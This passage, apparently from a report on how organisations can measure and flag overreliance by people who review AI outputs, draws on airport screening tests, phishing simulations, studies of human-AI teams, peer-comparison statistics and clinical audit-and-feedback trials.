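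At many European airports, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they resume screening, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). In *Aviation Security* (2016), the Government Accountability Office, which audits US federal agencies for Congress, says that US officers who miss a monthly target also have to retrain.

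The hit rate probably overestimates how well screeners detect real threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues sampled 600 projected images from a European airport where the average hit rate was 88%, and had 51 screeners judge how realistic they were. After correcting for oversampling missed images, they found that 34% looked unrealistic. In some, the weapon lay at an odd angle or seemed to pass through another object. In others, it was somewhere no terrorist would put it, such as on top of a small purse. Threats like these should be easier to spot than real ones.

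When the software put a threat inside a bag, only 8% of the images looked unrealistic, compared with 65% when it put the threat among loose items in a tray. The equivalent for an AI overseer might be a wrong figure, which will probably look more natural in a long, complicated draft than in a three-line reply.

Even an inflated hit rate can be useful for comparing people. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite earlier work in which screeners who did better on projected threats also did better on a certification test of threat detection. This supports ranking screeners by their scores, although the evidence comes from another test, not real smuggling attempts.

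It is less clear whether the projected threats make screeners better. People tend to miss things they rarely encounter, so more frequent threats should keep screeners alert, and the immediate feedback should help them learn. Riz à Porta and colleagues give both reasons, but their experiment measured only how realistic the images were.

American airports also use covert tests, in which someone tries to carry a threat item through a working checkpoint. An officer who misses it must stop that duty immediately and retrain. In 2015, findings from covert tests led the Transportation Security Administration, which runs the checkpoints, to retrain its whole screening workforce. Those tests covered equipment and procedures as well as officers, so they don't prove that the image scores were misleading. But they did cover parts of the job other than reading X-ray images.

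The administration also struggled to collect the scores. GAO found that some airports had failed to send theirs to the national database, which limited the scores' use in improving training. An AI oversight scheme could easily have the same problem if each department kept its own records of seeded errors.

### Simulated phishing emails

Many employers send their staff fake scam emails and record who clicks the link. Those who click usually see a page explaining what they missed. Researchers have followed employees through these exercises for years, and Hunter and colleagues use them as a model for reliance drills.

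People who fail a test don't necessarily do better on the next one. In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) followed 19,341 university employees through 17 campaigns of fake emails. Employees who had clicked on one fake email clicked on the next 20.0% of the time, compared with 9.3% for those who hadn't. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people. After adjusting for these, the researchers estimated that clicking and then being sent to the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points.

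People who clicked also saw the page, so the study can't fully separate the two effects, but its results suggest that the page's content matters. Pages that explained how scammers exploit emotions or mental shortcuts, or that urged people to report suspicious emails, largely removed the increase. Pages with an annotated copy of the fake email made it slightly larger. Hydari and colleagues suspect that some people grow bolder when they click and nothing bad happens.

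An earlier experiment, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), tested more than 14,000 employees of one company over 15 months. It also found that training employees after they clicked on a phishing email did not make them more resistant to phishing and could even make them more susceptible. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes the evidence across studies as contradictory and warns that the training can leave employees confused or overconfident.

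These studies support using planted tests to find people who need help, because some employees are more likely to click than others. They offer much less evidence that telling someone she failed will fix the problem. All of them measured responses to simulated emails, so they don't show how the same people would handle a real attack. Repeat clicking in Hydari's study was more common when two emails used similar tricks, which is a reason to vary the errors that overseers see.

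In their study of phishing exercises, Lain and colleagues also found that employees' reports of suspicious emails let the company detect new phishing campaigns quickly, with a manageable workload. Overseers could similarly report AI errors as they notice them. These reports would help the organisation fix the AI, but they couldn't be used to calculate an overreliance rate, because they would include only the errors that somebody caught.

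### When the AI is better than the reviewer

So far the overseer, or at least the specialist who checks her, has been able to recognise a wrong output. They become less likely to do so as AI improves.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) re-examined an experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people working with a chatbot answered difficult questions better than either the people or the chatbot alone. Bowman's team had attributed this partly to participants' skill at cross-examining the chatbot. But on the factual questions, conversations that led to right answers were shorter than those that led to wrong ones, and people did best when they didn't consult the chatbot at all. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants relied on their own knowledge when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the AI. A second set of questions, about long stories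 that participants had no time to read in full, did not show this pattern.

Answering when you know and deferring to the AI when you don't is a sensible way to get questions right, but it catches a smaller share of the AI's errors as the AI improves. Suppose an overseer knows the answer in 600 of 1,000 cases and accepts the AI's answer in the rest. If the AI makes 100 errors spread evenly across the cases, she accepts 40 of them, so her overreliance rate is 40%. If a newer AI makes only 20 errors, 18 of them in cases where she doesn't know the answer, her overreliance rate rises to 90%, even though her strategy hasn't changed.

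Seeded errors could hide this change. If the organisation plants them in randomly chosen cases, she will still catch 60%, because she still knows 60% of the answers. The organisation would then estimate her overreliance at 40%, even though she missed 90% of the AI's real errors.

Giving people time to investigate may not be enough either. In Recchia's main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. They saw an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and knew that the model was usually but not always right. They then spent about 20 minutes researching each question online. Half also received research guidelines written by the AI.

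GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants got 73% right with the guidelines and 74% without, so their research left them no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer. The research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones, though their confidence rose less for those. Some explained that they had found nothing to contradict the AI. Recchia and colleagues used people without expertise in these subjects, and specialists might do better. Still, the result is a good reason to have second reviewers reach their own answer before they see the AI's.

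Independent specialists also make mistakes, and their mistakes matter more when the AI is excellent. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems and their solutions from theoretical physicists. The researchers first concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had got several wrong, but when they consulted the physicists again, they found subtle errors in the physicists' solutions. Astra had been right in all of these cases, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

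Ansari's audit found the same problem on a larger scale. The physicists judged that the AI was at fault in only 12 of the 250 questions it had apparently failed. In 95 cases the AI's answer was right and the grading was wrong, often because the grading software didn't recognise an equivalent formula. In the other 143, the question or the reference answer was defective.

A specialist's mistakes in rechecking AI outputs can make a good overseer look bad. Suppose an AI gets 20 of 1,000 outputs wrong and a specialist rechecks them all. She finds 15 of the 20 errors but also marks 30 correct outputs as wrong, so the organisation records 45 errors. Overseers C and D each accept 6 of the 15 real errors she found. C also accepts the 30 correct outputs, while D wrongly rejects them, as the specialist did. The organisation's records therefore show C accepting 36 of the 45 errors and D accepting only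 6.

| | Genuine errors accepted (of 15) | Right outputs accepted (of 30 marked wrong) | Recorded overreliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 6 | 30 | 80% |
| D | 6 | 0 | 13% |

C is the better overseer because she catches as many real errors as D without rejecting the 30 correct outputs. A peer comparison would still flag C and hold up D as an example, because its figures measure agreement with the specialist, whether or not the specialist is right.

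The organisation can reduce this problem by having a second specialist confirm each recorded error before it counts against anyone. That specialist should work through the case alone, then read the AI's reasoning and write down exactly what is wrong with it. If nobody can identify the fault, the case should not count. Chandra and colleagues found the physicists' errors by reviewing disagreements in this way. Reviewing only disagreements would miss cases where the AI and the specialist made the same mistake, so a sample of agreements should also be reviewed.

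Seeded errors have less of this weakness. If an AI is right 98% of the time, changing the dose in one of its prescriptions will almost always make the prescription wrong, and nobody needs to be more skilled than the AI to know that. The more accurate the AI is, the more certain the organisation can be that the errors it plants are real errors. Seeded errors can show whether an overseer is still checking for mistakes she can recognise. Nobody on the team may be able to recognise the AI's remaining mistakes, so the organisation will need other safeguards for those, such as automatic checks on calculations or reviewers with more specialised knowledge.

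## Setting the benchmark and deciding whom to flag

Once an organisation knows how many wrong outputs each overseer accepted, it needs a benchmark and a rule for deciding which gaps matter. Overseer A from the earlier example accepted 12 of the 20 wrong outputs she received in a month, or 60%, while her typical peer accepted 40%. A may check carelessly, or she may have received errors that were harder to spot or had an unlucky month. The peer rate of 40% may also be too high.

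### Forming a fair peer group

A fair peer group consists of people who review the same kind of output from the same AI over the same period, with about the same time per case. If the group is too broad, people can look bad because of the job they do. *Design and Implementation of an Opioid Scorecard for Hospital System–Wide Peer Comparison* (Slovis, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a quarterly scorecard that Jefferson Health, a hospital system around Philadelphia, sends to prescribers. It compares each person's opioid prescriptions with those of others in the same specialty and the same division of the system. Even so, 386 of 2,034 prescribers (19%) counted as outliers on at least one of five measures. Slovis and colleagues accept that some, such as those in pain management or hospice care, may have good reasons to prescribe more than a typical physician. Two of the measures were simple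 counts of prescriptions and patients, so someone could exceed the threshold just by seeing more people.

People tend to dismiss a comparison they think is unfair. *Clinical performance comparators in audit and feedback* (Gude, Brown and colleagues, 2019) found this reaction in eight studies of clinicians that used interviews or similar methods. The clinicians objected to peer groups with different patients or to poor statistical adjustment.

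But a very narrow group can make the average unreliable. If A has only four colleagues and each saw 20 wrong outputs, their average is based on 80 cases and could easily be five percentage points too high or too low. Including A would also raise the average from 40% to 44% and hide part of the gap, so a small group's average should exclude the person being compared with it.

The organisation also has to decide who is responsible for each case. If one clerk edits an AI draft and another signs it, a missed error could count against either or both. This choice can greatly affect who gets flagged. Mehrotra, Adams and colleagues (2010), in *Is Physician Cost Profiling Ready for Prime Time?*, used claims data on more than 13,700 Massachusetts physicians to study how health insurers label doctors as low, average or high cost. Insurers usually assigned the cost of treating an illness to the doctor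 who had generated the largest share of it. When the researchers tried 11 other rules, 17% to 61% of doctors changed category, depending on the rule.

### Adjusting for case mix

Even in a fair group, some overseers will receive harder errors than others. The usual way to adjust for this is to estimate how many errors typical colleagues would have accepted if they had received the same ones:

*Observed-to-expected ratio = wrong outputs the overseer accepted ÷ wrong outputs typical colleagues would have accepted on the same cases*

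Suppose A's colleagues accept 60% of drafts that leave something out and 20% of drafts with a wrong figure. They see equal numbers of each, so their average is 40%. But 15 of A's 20 errors were omissions. Her colleagues would have accepted 9 of those and 1 of the 5 wrong figures, or 10 in total. A accepted 12, so her ratio is 12 ÷ 10 = 1.2, compared with 1.5 if the organisation had ignored the type of error. Multiplying 1.2 by the group's 40% gives an adjusted rate of 48%, so more than half of the gap between A and her colleagues came from the types of error she happened to get.

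Emory Healthcare, a hospital network in Atlanta, used this kind of ratio to compare how often its hospitalists (doctors who look after inpatients) prescribed certain broad-spectrum antibiotics. In *Association Between Peer Comparison Feedback and Hospitalist Antibiotic Prescribing*, Witt, Prakash-Asrani and colleagues (2026) explain that the expected figure accounted for how many of a doctor's patients had sepsis, end-stage kidney disease or a urinary tract infection, all of which earlier work had linked to heavier use of these drugs. But in the researchers' analysis, the characteristics they measured explained almost none of the variation in prescribing. A ratio can adjust only for what the organisation records, so a high ratio may still reflect difficult cases.

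An AI overseer's expected figure should account for things outside her control that make errors harder to catch, such as the type of error, the length of the document and the time her employer allows. It shouldn't account for how fast she chooses to work, because hurrying may be why she misses errors. Inexperience is a harder case, because comparing novices only with novices is fairer to them but can make a dangerous rate look normal. The organisation can avoid most of these decisions by planting the same errors in everyone's work.

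### Control limits and funnel plots

From here on, suppose A's errors were no harder to spot than anyone else's. If her true rate were 40%, she would have about a 5.7% chance of accepting 12 or more of 20 wrong outputs. In a team of thirty people who all had a true rate of 40%, one or two would do so in a typical month, so one month at 60% doesn't justify a flag.

A funnel plot shows how much variation to expect from chance. Each overseer is a point, with the number of wrong outputs she saw along the bottom and the share she accepted up the side. A horizontal line marks the group's rate, and curved control limits above and below it mark the range in which chance would usually put someone whose true rate equals the group's:

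*Control limits = group rate ± z × √(group rate × (1 − group rate) ÷ number of wrong outputs seen)*

The part after z is the standard error, which measures how much an overseer's figure tends to vary by chance. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* (Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues, 2023) reviews these methods and describes two common sets of limits. Setting z to 1.96 gives 95% limits, and a result outside them on the bad side is an "alert". Setting z to 3.09 gives 99.8% limits, and a result beyond those on the bad side is an "alarm".

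The limits narrow as cases accumulate, which gives the plot its funnel shape. With 20 wrong outputs and a group rate of 40%, the 95% limits are about 19% and 61%, so A is just inside. With 100 wrong outputs, they are about 30% and 50%. If A had accepted 60 of 100, she would be about four standard errors above the group rate, so chance would be a very poor explanation for the difference.

Collecting that many errors takes a long time when the AI rarely errs. Reviewer A checks 400 outputs a month. If 1% are wrong, she sees four errors a month, so she needs five months to see 20 and more than two years to see 100. The organisation may have replaced the AI by then, and her figure would describe her work with a system she no longer uses. Planting extra errors is the only practical way to judge an individual sooner.

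### How many flags will be false

If an organisation has 200 equally good overseers and flags anyone whose reliance is more than two standard errors above the average, it will wrongly flag about 2.3% of them, or about five people, by chance alone. About five others will look unusually careful, also by chance. If the organisation repeats this every quarter, about 18 of the 200 will be wrongly flagged at least once within a year.

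A stricter limit prevents most false flags but misses more people with a real problem. The table shows both effects for a group rate of 40%.

| Wrong outputs seen | Flag anyone who accepts | Chance of flagging someone whose true rate is 40% | Chance of flagging someone whose true rate is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13 or more (two standard errors) | 2.1% | 42% |
| 20 | 15 or more (99.8% limit) | 0.2% | 13% |
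| 100 | 50 or more (two standard errors) | 2.7% | 98% |
| 100 | 56 or more (99.8% limit) | 0.1% | 82% |

With 20 errors per overseer, no limit works well. If 180 of the 200 overseers had a true rate of 40% and the other 20 had a true rate of 60%, the two-standard-error rule would flag about 12 people. About four of them would be from the 40% group, and the rule would miss about 12 of the 20 people in the 60% group.

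Pavlou and colleagues recommend adjusting for the number of people being compared. The simplest correction limits the chance of even one false flag, but it may be so strict that it misses many real outliers. They suggest controlling the false discovery rate instead, which means setting the limit so that most people flagged are real outliers.

The control limits above also assume that everyone has the same true rate. Pavlou and colleagues explain that this assumption often fails, partly because case-mix adjustment is imperfect. They analysed deaths after 97,173 heart operations at 41 hospitals in England and Wales, and estimated that the variance between hospitals was about 4.4 times what chance would produce. Several hospitals looked like outliers under uncorrected 95% limits, but only two did when the limits allowed for the extra variation, and one of those had fewer deaths than expected.

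Wider limits can also hide real differences. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as 'in control'*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, warns that systematic differences may exist among units with results inside the limits. An overseer inside the limits may likewise be worse than her colleagues, but the organisation may have too few cases to tell.

### Shrinking small samples toward the average

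Control limits help decide whether an overseer is unusual, but they don't give the best estimate of her true rate. If A accepted 12 of 20, her true rate is probably below 60%, because most overseers are closer to 40% and an extreme figure from a small sample usually owes something to luck. Shrinkage corrects for this by moving her figure toward the group's:

*Weight = variance of true rates ÷ (variance of true rates + variance due to chance)*

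*Shrunken estimate = group rate + weight × (her rate − group rate)*

Suppose true rates vary between overseers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (a variance of 0.01). With 20 wrong outputs, the variance due to chance is 0.4 × 0.6 ÷ 20 = 0.012. The weight on A's own rate is 0.01 ÷ 0.022, or 0.45, so her estimate is 40% plus 0.45 of the 20-point gap, or about 49%. If she had accepted 60 of 100 wrong outputs, the variance due to chance would fall to 0.0024, the weight would rise to 0.81, and the estimate would be about 56%.

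Managers can also use this method to calculate the chance that someone's true rate is high enough to need attention. If they set the threshold at 50%, the chance that A's true rate is above it is about 45% after 20 errors and 92% after 100.

These estimates depend heavily on how much overseers really differ. If the standard deviation were 5 points instead of 10, A's estimate would be about 43% after 20 errors and 50% after 100. An organisation has to estimate this spread from its own records by checking how much more its overseers' figures vary than chance would explain. Its first few months of data may be too sparse for that, which is a good reason to collect more before flagging anyone.

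### Misclassified doctors

Flagging individuals can go badly, as insurers' attempts to label doctors show. Some insurers charge patients less to see "low-cost" doctors, so a doctor who is wrongly labeled can lose patients and income. Mehrotra and colleagues calculated the reliability of each doctor's cost score, meaning the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between doctors. Reliability plays the same role as the weight in the shrinkage formula.

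Researchers often treat 70% as the minimum acceptable reliability, and 59% of the doctors had scores less reliable than that. Mehrotra and colleagues estimated that a system that labelled the cheapest quarter of doctors "lower cost" would misclassify about 22% of all doctors. Half of the internists labelled "lower cost" would not belong in that category.

Insurers often try to solve this problem by requiring a minimum number of cases, such as 30. Mehrotra and colleagues found that the number of cases was a poor guide to reliability. Two doctors could each have more than 250 cases, yet one doctor's score could be almost 95% reliable while the other's reliability was low. Reliability also depends on how much doctors differ from each other and how much costs vary from case to case. The same is true of overseers. Overseer A's figure would reach 70% reliability after 56 wrong outputs if overseers'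 true rates had a standard deviation of 10 points, but it would take 224 if the standard deviation were 5 points.

Organisations often assign labels to a fixed share of a ranking, such as the most expensive quarter. *Incorporating statistical uncertainty in the use of physician cost profiles* (Adams, McGlynn and colleagues, 2010) compared this method with a statistical test for 8,689 doctors with at least 30 cases each. Of the 2,184 doctors the ranking labelled high-cost, 1,154, more than half, did not differ significantly from the average for their specialty. Similarly, an organisation that flags "the worst 10%" of its overseers will always flag some, even if all of them are equally good.

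Adams and colleagues point out that doctors want to avoid undeserved labels, while insurers worry about missing doctors who really are expensive. Loosening their test from a 5% to a 20% significance level raised the share of doctors labelled either high-cost or low-cost from 25% to 42%. No threshold is neutral, so managers should choose one based on what will happen to the people they flag. A loose threshold is reasonable if a flag leads only to someone rereading a few drafts, but not if it affects pay.

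These error rates don't transfer directly to AI oversight. Medical costs are extremely noisy, since one very ill patient can distort a doctor's score, whereas an overseer either accepts an error or doesn't. But A's score rests on only 20 errors, while the typical internist in Adams's data had almost 400 cases.

If individual figures are unreliable, one option is to measure teams instead. When Mehrotra, Adams and Thomas (2010) tried this with groups of physicians, the group scores were more reliable but didn't predict individual members' performance well. A team's overreliance rate can therefore show that the team needs help without identifying which members need it.

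### Whether overseers really differ

Peer comparison makes sense only if some overseers are consistently worse than others. Research on AI oversight gives some reason to think so, but no good estimate of how large the differences are.

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment, which involved 1,339 Greek teachers. Each teacher saw a piece of student work with a proposed grade of 5 out of 10 and a checklist of which answers were right. The work deserved either an 8, which made the proposed grade too harsh, or a 2, which made it too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had proposed the grade and others that an AI had, then measured how far each teacher's own grade was from the grade the work deserved.

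When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up about 0.3 points further from the fair grade, after statistical adjustment, than teachers who thought it came from a colleague. The AI group's error was 22% larger. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no clear difference. The label's effect on harsh grades was strongest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or considered themselves good with technology.

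Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* (2026), a summary of the research, says that younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade, but the subgroup results support a narrower claim. They measure how much worse each group did with an AI label than with a human one, so a group could show a large difference and still grade accurately overall. Goulas and colleagues also urge caution about comparing subgroups because some confidence intervals overlap.

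The main limitation for a peer-comparison scheme is that each teacher graded only one piece of work. Flagging individuals assumes that a teacher who defers to the AI one week will do so again the next, and the experiment can't test this. It does give another reason to adjust for case mix, because teachers' final grades were further from the fair grade when the proposed grade was too lenient, regardless of who was said to have proposed it. An overseer whose AI tends to be too lenient could therefore look worse than a colleague whose AI tends to be too harsh.

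The effect of AI also varies among radiologists. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* analysed 140 radiologists reading chest X-rays and found that years of experience, specialist training in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who would benefit. An organisation therefore has to measure both its senior staff and its novices, rather than assume that only the novices are at risk.

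People who are better at resisting wrong advice may also make less use of right advice. In an art task reported in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), participants who performed better when the AI misled them tended to be less accurate when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). An organisation should therefore set limits both on how often people follow wrong advice and on how often they reject right advice.

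The under-reliance rate is also much quicker to measure, because right outputs are so common. In one month, A rejected only 4 of 380 right outputs, compared with 20 for her typical peer. That gap is nearly four standard errors, so the organisation can already be confident that she accepts right outputs more readily than her colleagues. But B rejected none and still caught more errors than A, so the organisation can't tell from this rate whether A is careless.

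### When the whole group defers too much

Even perfect statistics only show how an overseer differs from her benchmark. If everyone in a team accepts too many wrong outputs, a peer average makes that look normal. The ten British breast-screening readers described earlier caught far fewer of the cancers the AI had missed when they saw its prompts than when they worked alone. A hospital that compared them only with one another would not have noticed the drop.

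Choosing a fairer peer group can make this problem worse. Emory calculated its expected figures separately for each hospital, because medical leaders and focus groups thought doctors would find that more credible. But prescribing varied greatly between hospitals when the study began, and Witt and colleagues' model attributed more of the variation to differences between hospitals than between doctors within them. A doctor at a hospital where everyone prescribed heavily could therefore receive a reassuring report.

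A whole group can also rely on AI too little. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations about whether to release defendants before trial. Of these judges, 90% did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most made override decisions that were no better than random. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight. In groups like these, someone who follows the AI more than her peers may be the best overseer, but comparing her with the peer average would make her look overreliant.

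The main alternatives to the peer average are the best peers' results and a fixed standard. The table uses invented figures for A's team.

| Benchmark | Overreliance rate | What a worse figure suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer average | 40% | The overseer differs from most colleagues | It hides a failing that everyone shares |
| Best peers | 25% | Someone in the same job does better | The best may have been lucky, or may also be poor |
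| Fixed standard | 15% | The overseer accepts errors that a competent person would catch | The standard may come from easier conditions |

Medical feedback schemes have mostly used other clinicians' performance as the benchmark, often without explaining why. Of the 146 randomized trials that Gude and colleagues reviewed, 88 compared clinicians with their peers and 16 used an explicit target. Only eight gave a reason for their choice. One team wanted doctors to use a particular drug more often but left out the peer figure, because overall use was so low that the comparison might have discouraged the doctors.

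### Using the best peers

In medicine, a standard version of the best-peers benchmark is the achievable benchmark of care, which is the average performance of the top 10%. Because colleagues have reached it, it is harder to dismiss as unrealistic than a number a manager made up.

*Improving Quality Improvement Using Achievable Benchmarks for Physician Feedback* (Kiefe et al., 2001) tested the achievable benchmark with 70 physicians in Alabama and 2,978 of their patients with diabetes. All the physicians received a review of their patients' charts and feedback on their own performance, and a randomly chosen half also received the benchmark. The share of patients who got a flu vaccine rose from 40% to 58% in the benchmark group and from 40% to 46% in the other. Foot examinations and tests of long-term glucose control also improved more in the benchmark group.

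Doctors know how to vaccinate patients and examine their feet but may forget to do it. Catching an AI's mistakes is harder, so knowing that the best colleagues accept only 25% of wrong outputs may not help an overseer who can't tell how they do it. Gude and colleagues also warn that low performers may reject a very high benchmark as unachievable.

Small samples create a further problem because some people rank near the top by luck. If 200 overseers all had a true rate of 40% and saw 20 wrong outputs each, the best tenth would have an average rate of about 21%. The organisation would then be asking everyone to match a rate that nobody could sustain. It can avoid this by choosing the best peers from one quarter's figures and calculating the benchmark from the same people's results in the next quarter. In this example, their average would return to about 40%, showing that they were no better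 than the other overseers.

### Using a fixed standard

A fixed standard doesn't depend on how well colleagues do with the AI, so it can reveal a failing that the whole group shares. An organisation could give several competent people a realistic amount of time to find planted errors and measure the share they miss. If they miss 15%, that becomes the standard. Alternatively, it could have overseers work through a sample of cases without the AI and compare their accuracy with and without it.

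Everyone in the same role should have the same unaided standard. A would have made most of the errors she accepted from the AI even without it, so a personal standard would make her look better than B, who catches more errors.

The algorithm's performance can also serve as a benchmark. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, researchers in the bail study calculated what would have happened if the algorithm had chosen whom to release while releasing the same share of defendants as each judge. On average, pretrial misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. Comparing judges only with one another would have largely hidden this gap.

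A fixed standard needs updating. It will be too demanding if a new version of the AI makes subtler mistakes, and it will stop encouraging improvement if almost everyone meets it. Clinicians also tend to reject a target if they don't respect whoever set it, according to Gude and colleagues.

An organisation should first use the fixed standard to judge the group as a whole. If the standard is 15% and the average is 40%, flagging nearly everyone would be pointless. The more likely causes are too little time, a confusing display or errors that staff have never learned to recognise, and managers should fix those. Peer comparison is then useful for finding people who differ from the rest, including those who catch far more errors and could show others how. Trials with clinicians address the separate question of which benchmark changes people's behaviour most.

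### What to do with a flag

Pavlou and colleagues treat an alert as a sign that standards may be slipping, which the hospital or doctor should be told about, and an alarm as a concerning result that might lead to a review. Neither establishes whether the care was bad. Jefferson's scorecards work similarly. Chief medical officers receive a list of extreme outliers so they can find out who has an unusual practice and who is unaware of their habits.

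If A's figure crosses the limit, someone should first check the record. A specialist could reread the outputs she accepted that were recorded as wrong, confirm the errors and judge whether a competent person would have caught them in the time available. Her manager could then check whether she had an unusual workload or share of hard cases that month.

If none of this explains the figure, the organisation should plant more errors in her work and judge her on those results alone. The original 20 errors are no longer a fair test, because the organisation singled her out for doing badly on them. If she accepts 24 of 40 new errors (60%) while her colleagues still accept 40%, she is about 2.6 standard errors above them. That is a good reason to go through the errors she missed with her, but still too little evidence to discipline her.

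## What randomized trials of feedback to clinicians found

Researchers have run hundreds of randomized trials in which clinicians received figures on their own practice. The feedback usually improved care slightly, but a few schemes produced large gains and many produced none. Most of the trials concern prescribing or test ordering, where doctors often know what the guidelines recommend but don't follow them.

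### The average effect

The largest review is *Audit and feedback* (2025), which Ivers, Yogasingam and colleagues wrote for Cochrane, a publisher of systematic reviews of medical research. They searched for trials up to June 2020 and found 292. Physicians received the feedback in 81% of these trials, and 47% of the trials targeted prescribing.

Ivers and colleagues estimated the effect of feedback from 177 trials that compared it with a control condition and measured how often clinicians did what they were supposed to do. These trials reported 558 outcomes. The median improvement was 2.7 percentage points, and the middle half of the results ran from 0.0 to 8.6 points. The weighted mean improvement was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2). Ivers and colleagues rate the certainty of this estimate as moderate.

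The mean is more than twice the median, probably in large part because a minority of trials found very big improvements. If five trials found gains of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 20 points, the median would be 3 and the mean would be 6. The two figures also weight the evidence differently. The median counts all 558 outcomes equally, so a trial that reported ten outcomes counts ten times. To calculate the mean, Ivers and colleagues adjusted for trials that reported several outcomes and gave more weight to trials that provided more information.

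A hospital planning a single scheme should give more weight to the median, which is closer to what a typical scheme achieves, and keep in mind that at least a quarter of the outcomes showed no improvement. A health ministry funding a hundred schemes could reasonably plan around the mean, because a few large successes would make up for many failures.

Neither figure measures the effect of feedback alone, because most of the trials combined it with something else, usually education and sometimes reminders. Interventions with more of these additions tended to have larger effects. Ivers and colleagues also judged that 39% of the trials had a high risk of bias.

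*How effective are social norms interventions in changing the clinical behaviours* (Tang, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 116 trials that tried to influence health workers by showing them what other people do or think. It came closer to isolating the effect of comparison because it identified which components of each trial the intervention group received and the control group did not. It expressed every effect in standard deviations to combine different kinds of outcome.

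The average effect was 0.08 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.10). In the 33 cases that used only comparison with others, usually alongside the person's own figure, it was 0.05. These effects are small. If half of all patients would have received the recommended care anyway, an effect of 0.08 would raise that share to about 54%, and an effect of 0.05 to about 52%.

Tang's average depends on the statistical method. It was 0.08 in an analysis dominated by large trials and 0.16 in one that gave small trials more weight, so the small trials must have tended to find larger effects. This may be because researchers can deliver feedback more carefully to a few clinics than to a whole country. But Tang and colleagues also found signs that some trials with disappointing results were never published, which would inflate the average.

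### Which kinds of feedback work better

Ivers and colleagues found larger effects when clinicians received their own figures instead of their team's, and when the feedback compared them with top performers or a benchmark. Effects were also larger when the scheme involved a local champion whom the recipients already knew, used interactive formats, helped recipients engage with the figures, or included an action plan. Clinicians who started from a low level improved more, since someone who already follows the guideline for 95% of patients has little room to improve.

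Some features made no clear difference, including comparison with the average of all peers. Repeated feedback went with smaller effects, which surprised the researchers.

These results come from exploratory meta-regressions, which compare trials with one another. Nobody randomly assigned which trials had a local champion. A hospital that can recruit a respected champion may also have keener managers or more money, either of which could explain its better results. Tang and colleagues made similar comparisons and found the opposite on several points.

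| Feature | Ivers and colleagues | Tang and colleagues (effects in standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Larger effects with top peers or a benchmark, no clear effect of using the average | 0.06 with a benchmark such as the top 10%, 0.11 with the average |
| Frequency | Smaller effects when repeated | 0.25 when delivered once, 0.06 when delivered more often |
| Format | Larger effects with interactive formats | −0.01 face to face, 0.23 by website |
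| Messenger | Larger effects with a local champion | 0.30 with a message from a credible source |

The two reviews agree about frequency, but this does not show that a second report undoes the benefit of the first. Tang and colleagues suggest that organisations may send frequent feedback when a habit is especially hard to change, which would make frequent feedback look less effective. Their figure for credible sources is also uncertain because it rests on only seven comparisons.

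Trials that randomly assign clinicians to different versions of feedback give better evidence about design. Ivers and colleagues report that such trials support including a peer comparison rather than none, and helping clinicians identify and act on the most important problems. The Alabama diabetes trial described earlier directly supports showing people the results of the best peers, but it is only one trial, and the reviews disagree about whether its result holds more widely.

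### Comparing doctors with the best prescribers

Viruses cause the vast majority of coughs, colds and similar infections. Antibiotics don't work against viruses, but doctors often prescribe them anyway. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices* (2016), Meeker, Linder and colleagues tested three ways of discouraging this among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in and around Boston and Los Angeles. Persell, Friedberg and colleagues (2013), in *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, set out the plan for the trial:

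- **Peer comparison:** Every month or two, each clinician received an email with the share of visits at which she had prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic and the cut-off for the best 10% of clinicians in her region.
- **Accountable justification:** A clinician who ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections had to type a reason, which other clinicians could read in the patient's record. If she left it blank, the record would state that she had given no justification.
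- **Suggested alternatives:** The software showed the clinician a list of other treatments before she completed the prescription.

Clinicians in the best 10% received an email with the subject line "You are a top performer." Everyone else received the message "You are not a top performer. You are prescribing too many unnecessary antibiotics." The researchers deliberately left out the average because people who learn they are already better than average may relax.

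The researchers randomly assigned practices to all eight combinations of the three interventions, including none. This factorial design let one trial test all three. The researchers assigned whole practices, each in its own building, so that clinicians in different groups would be less likely to influence one another. They offered everyone, including the control group, a short course on the guidelines and payment for taking part.

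| Group | Unnecessary prescribing at the start | At month 18 | Extra fall compared with control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points (1.6 to 6.9) |

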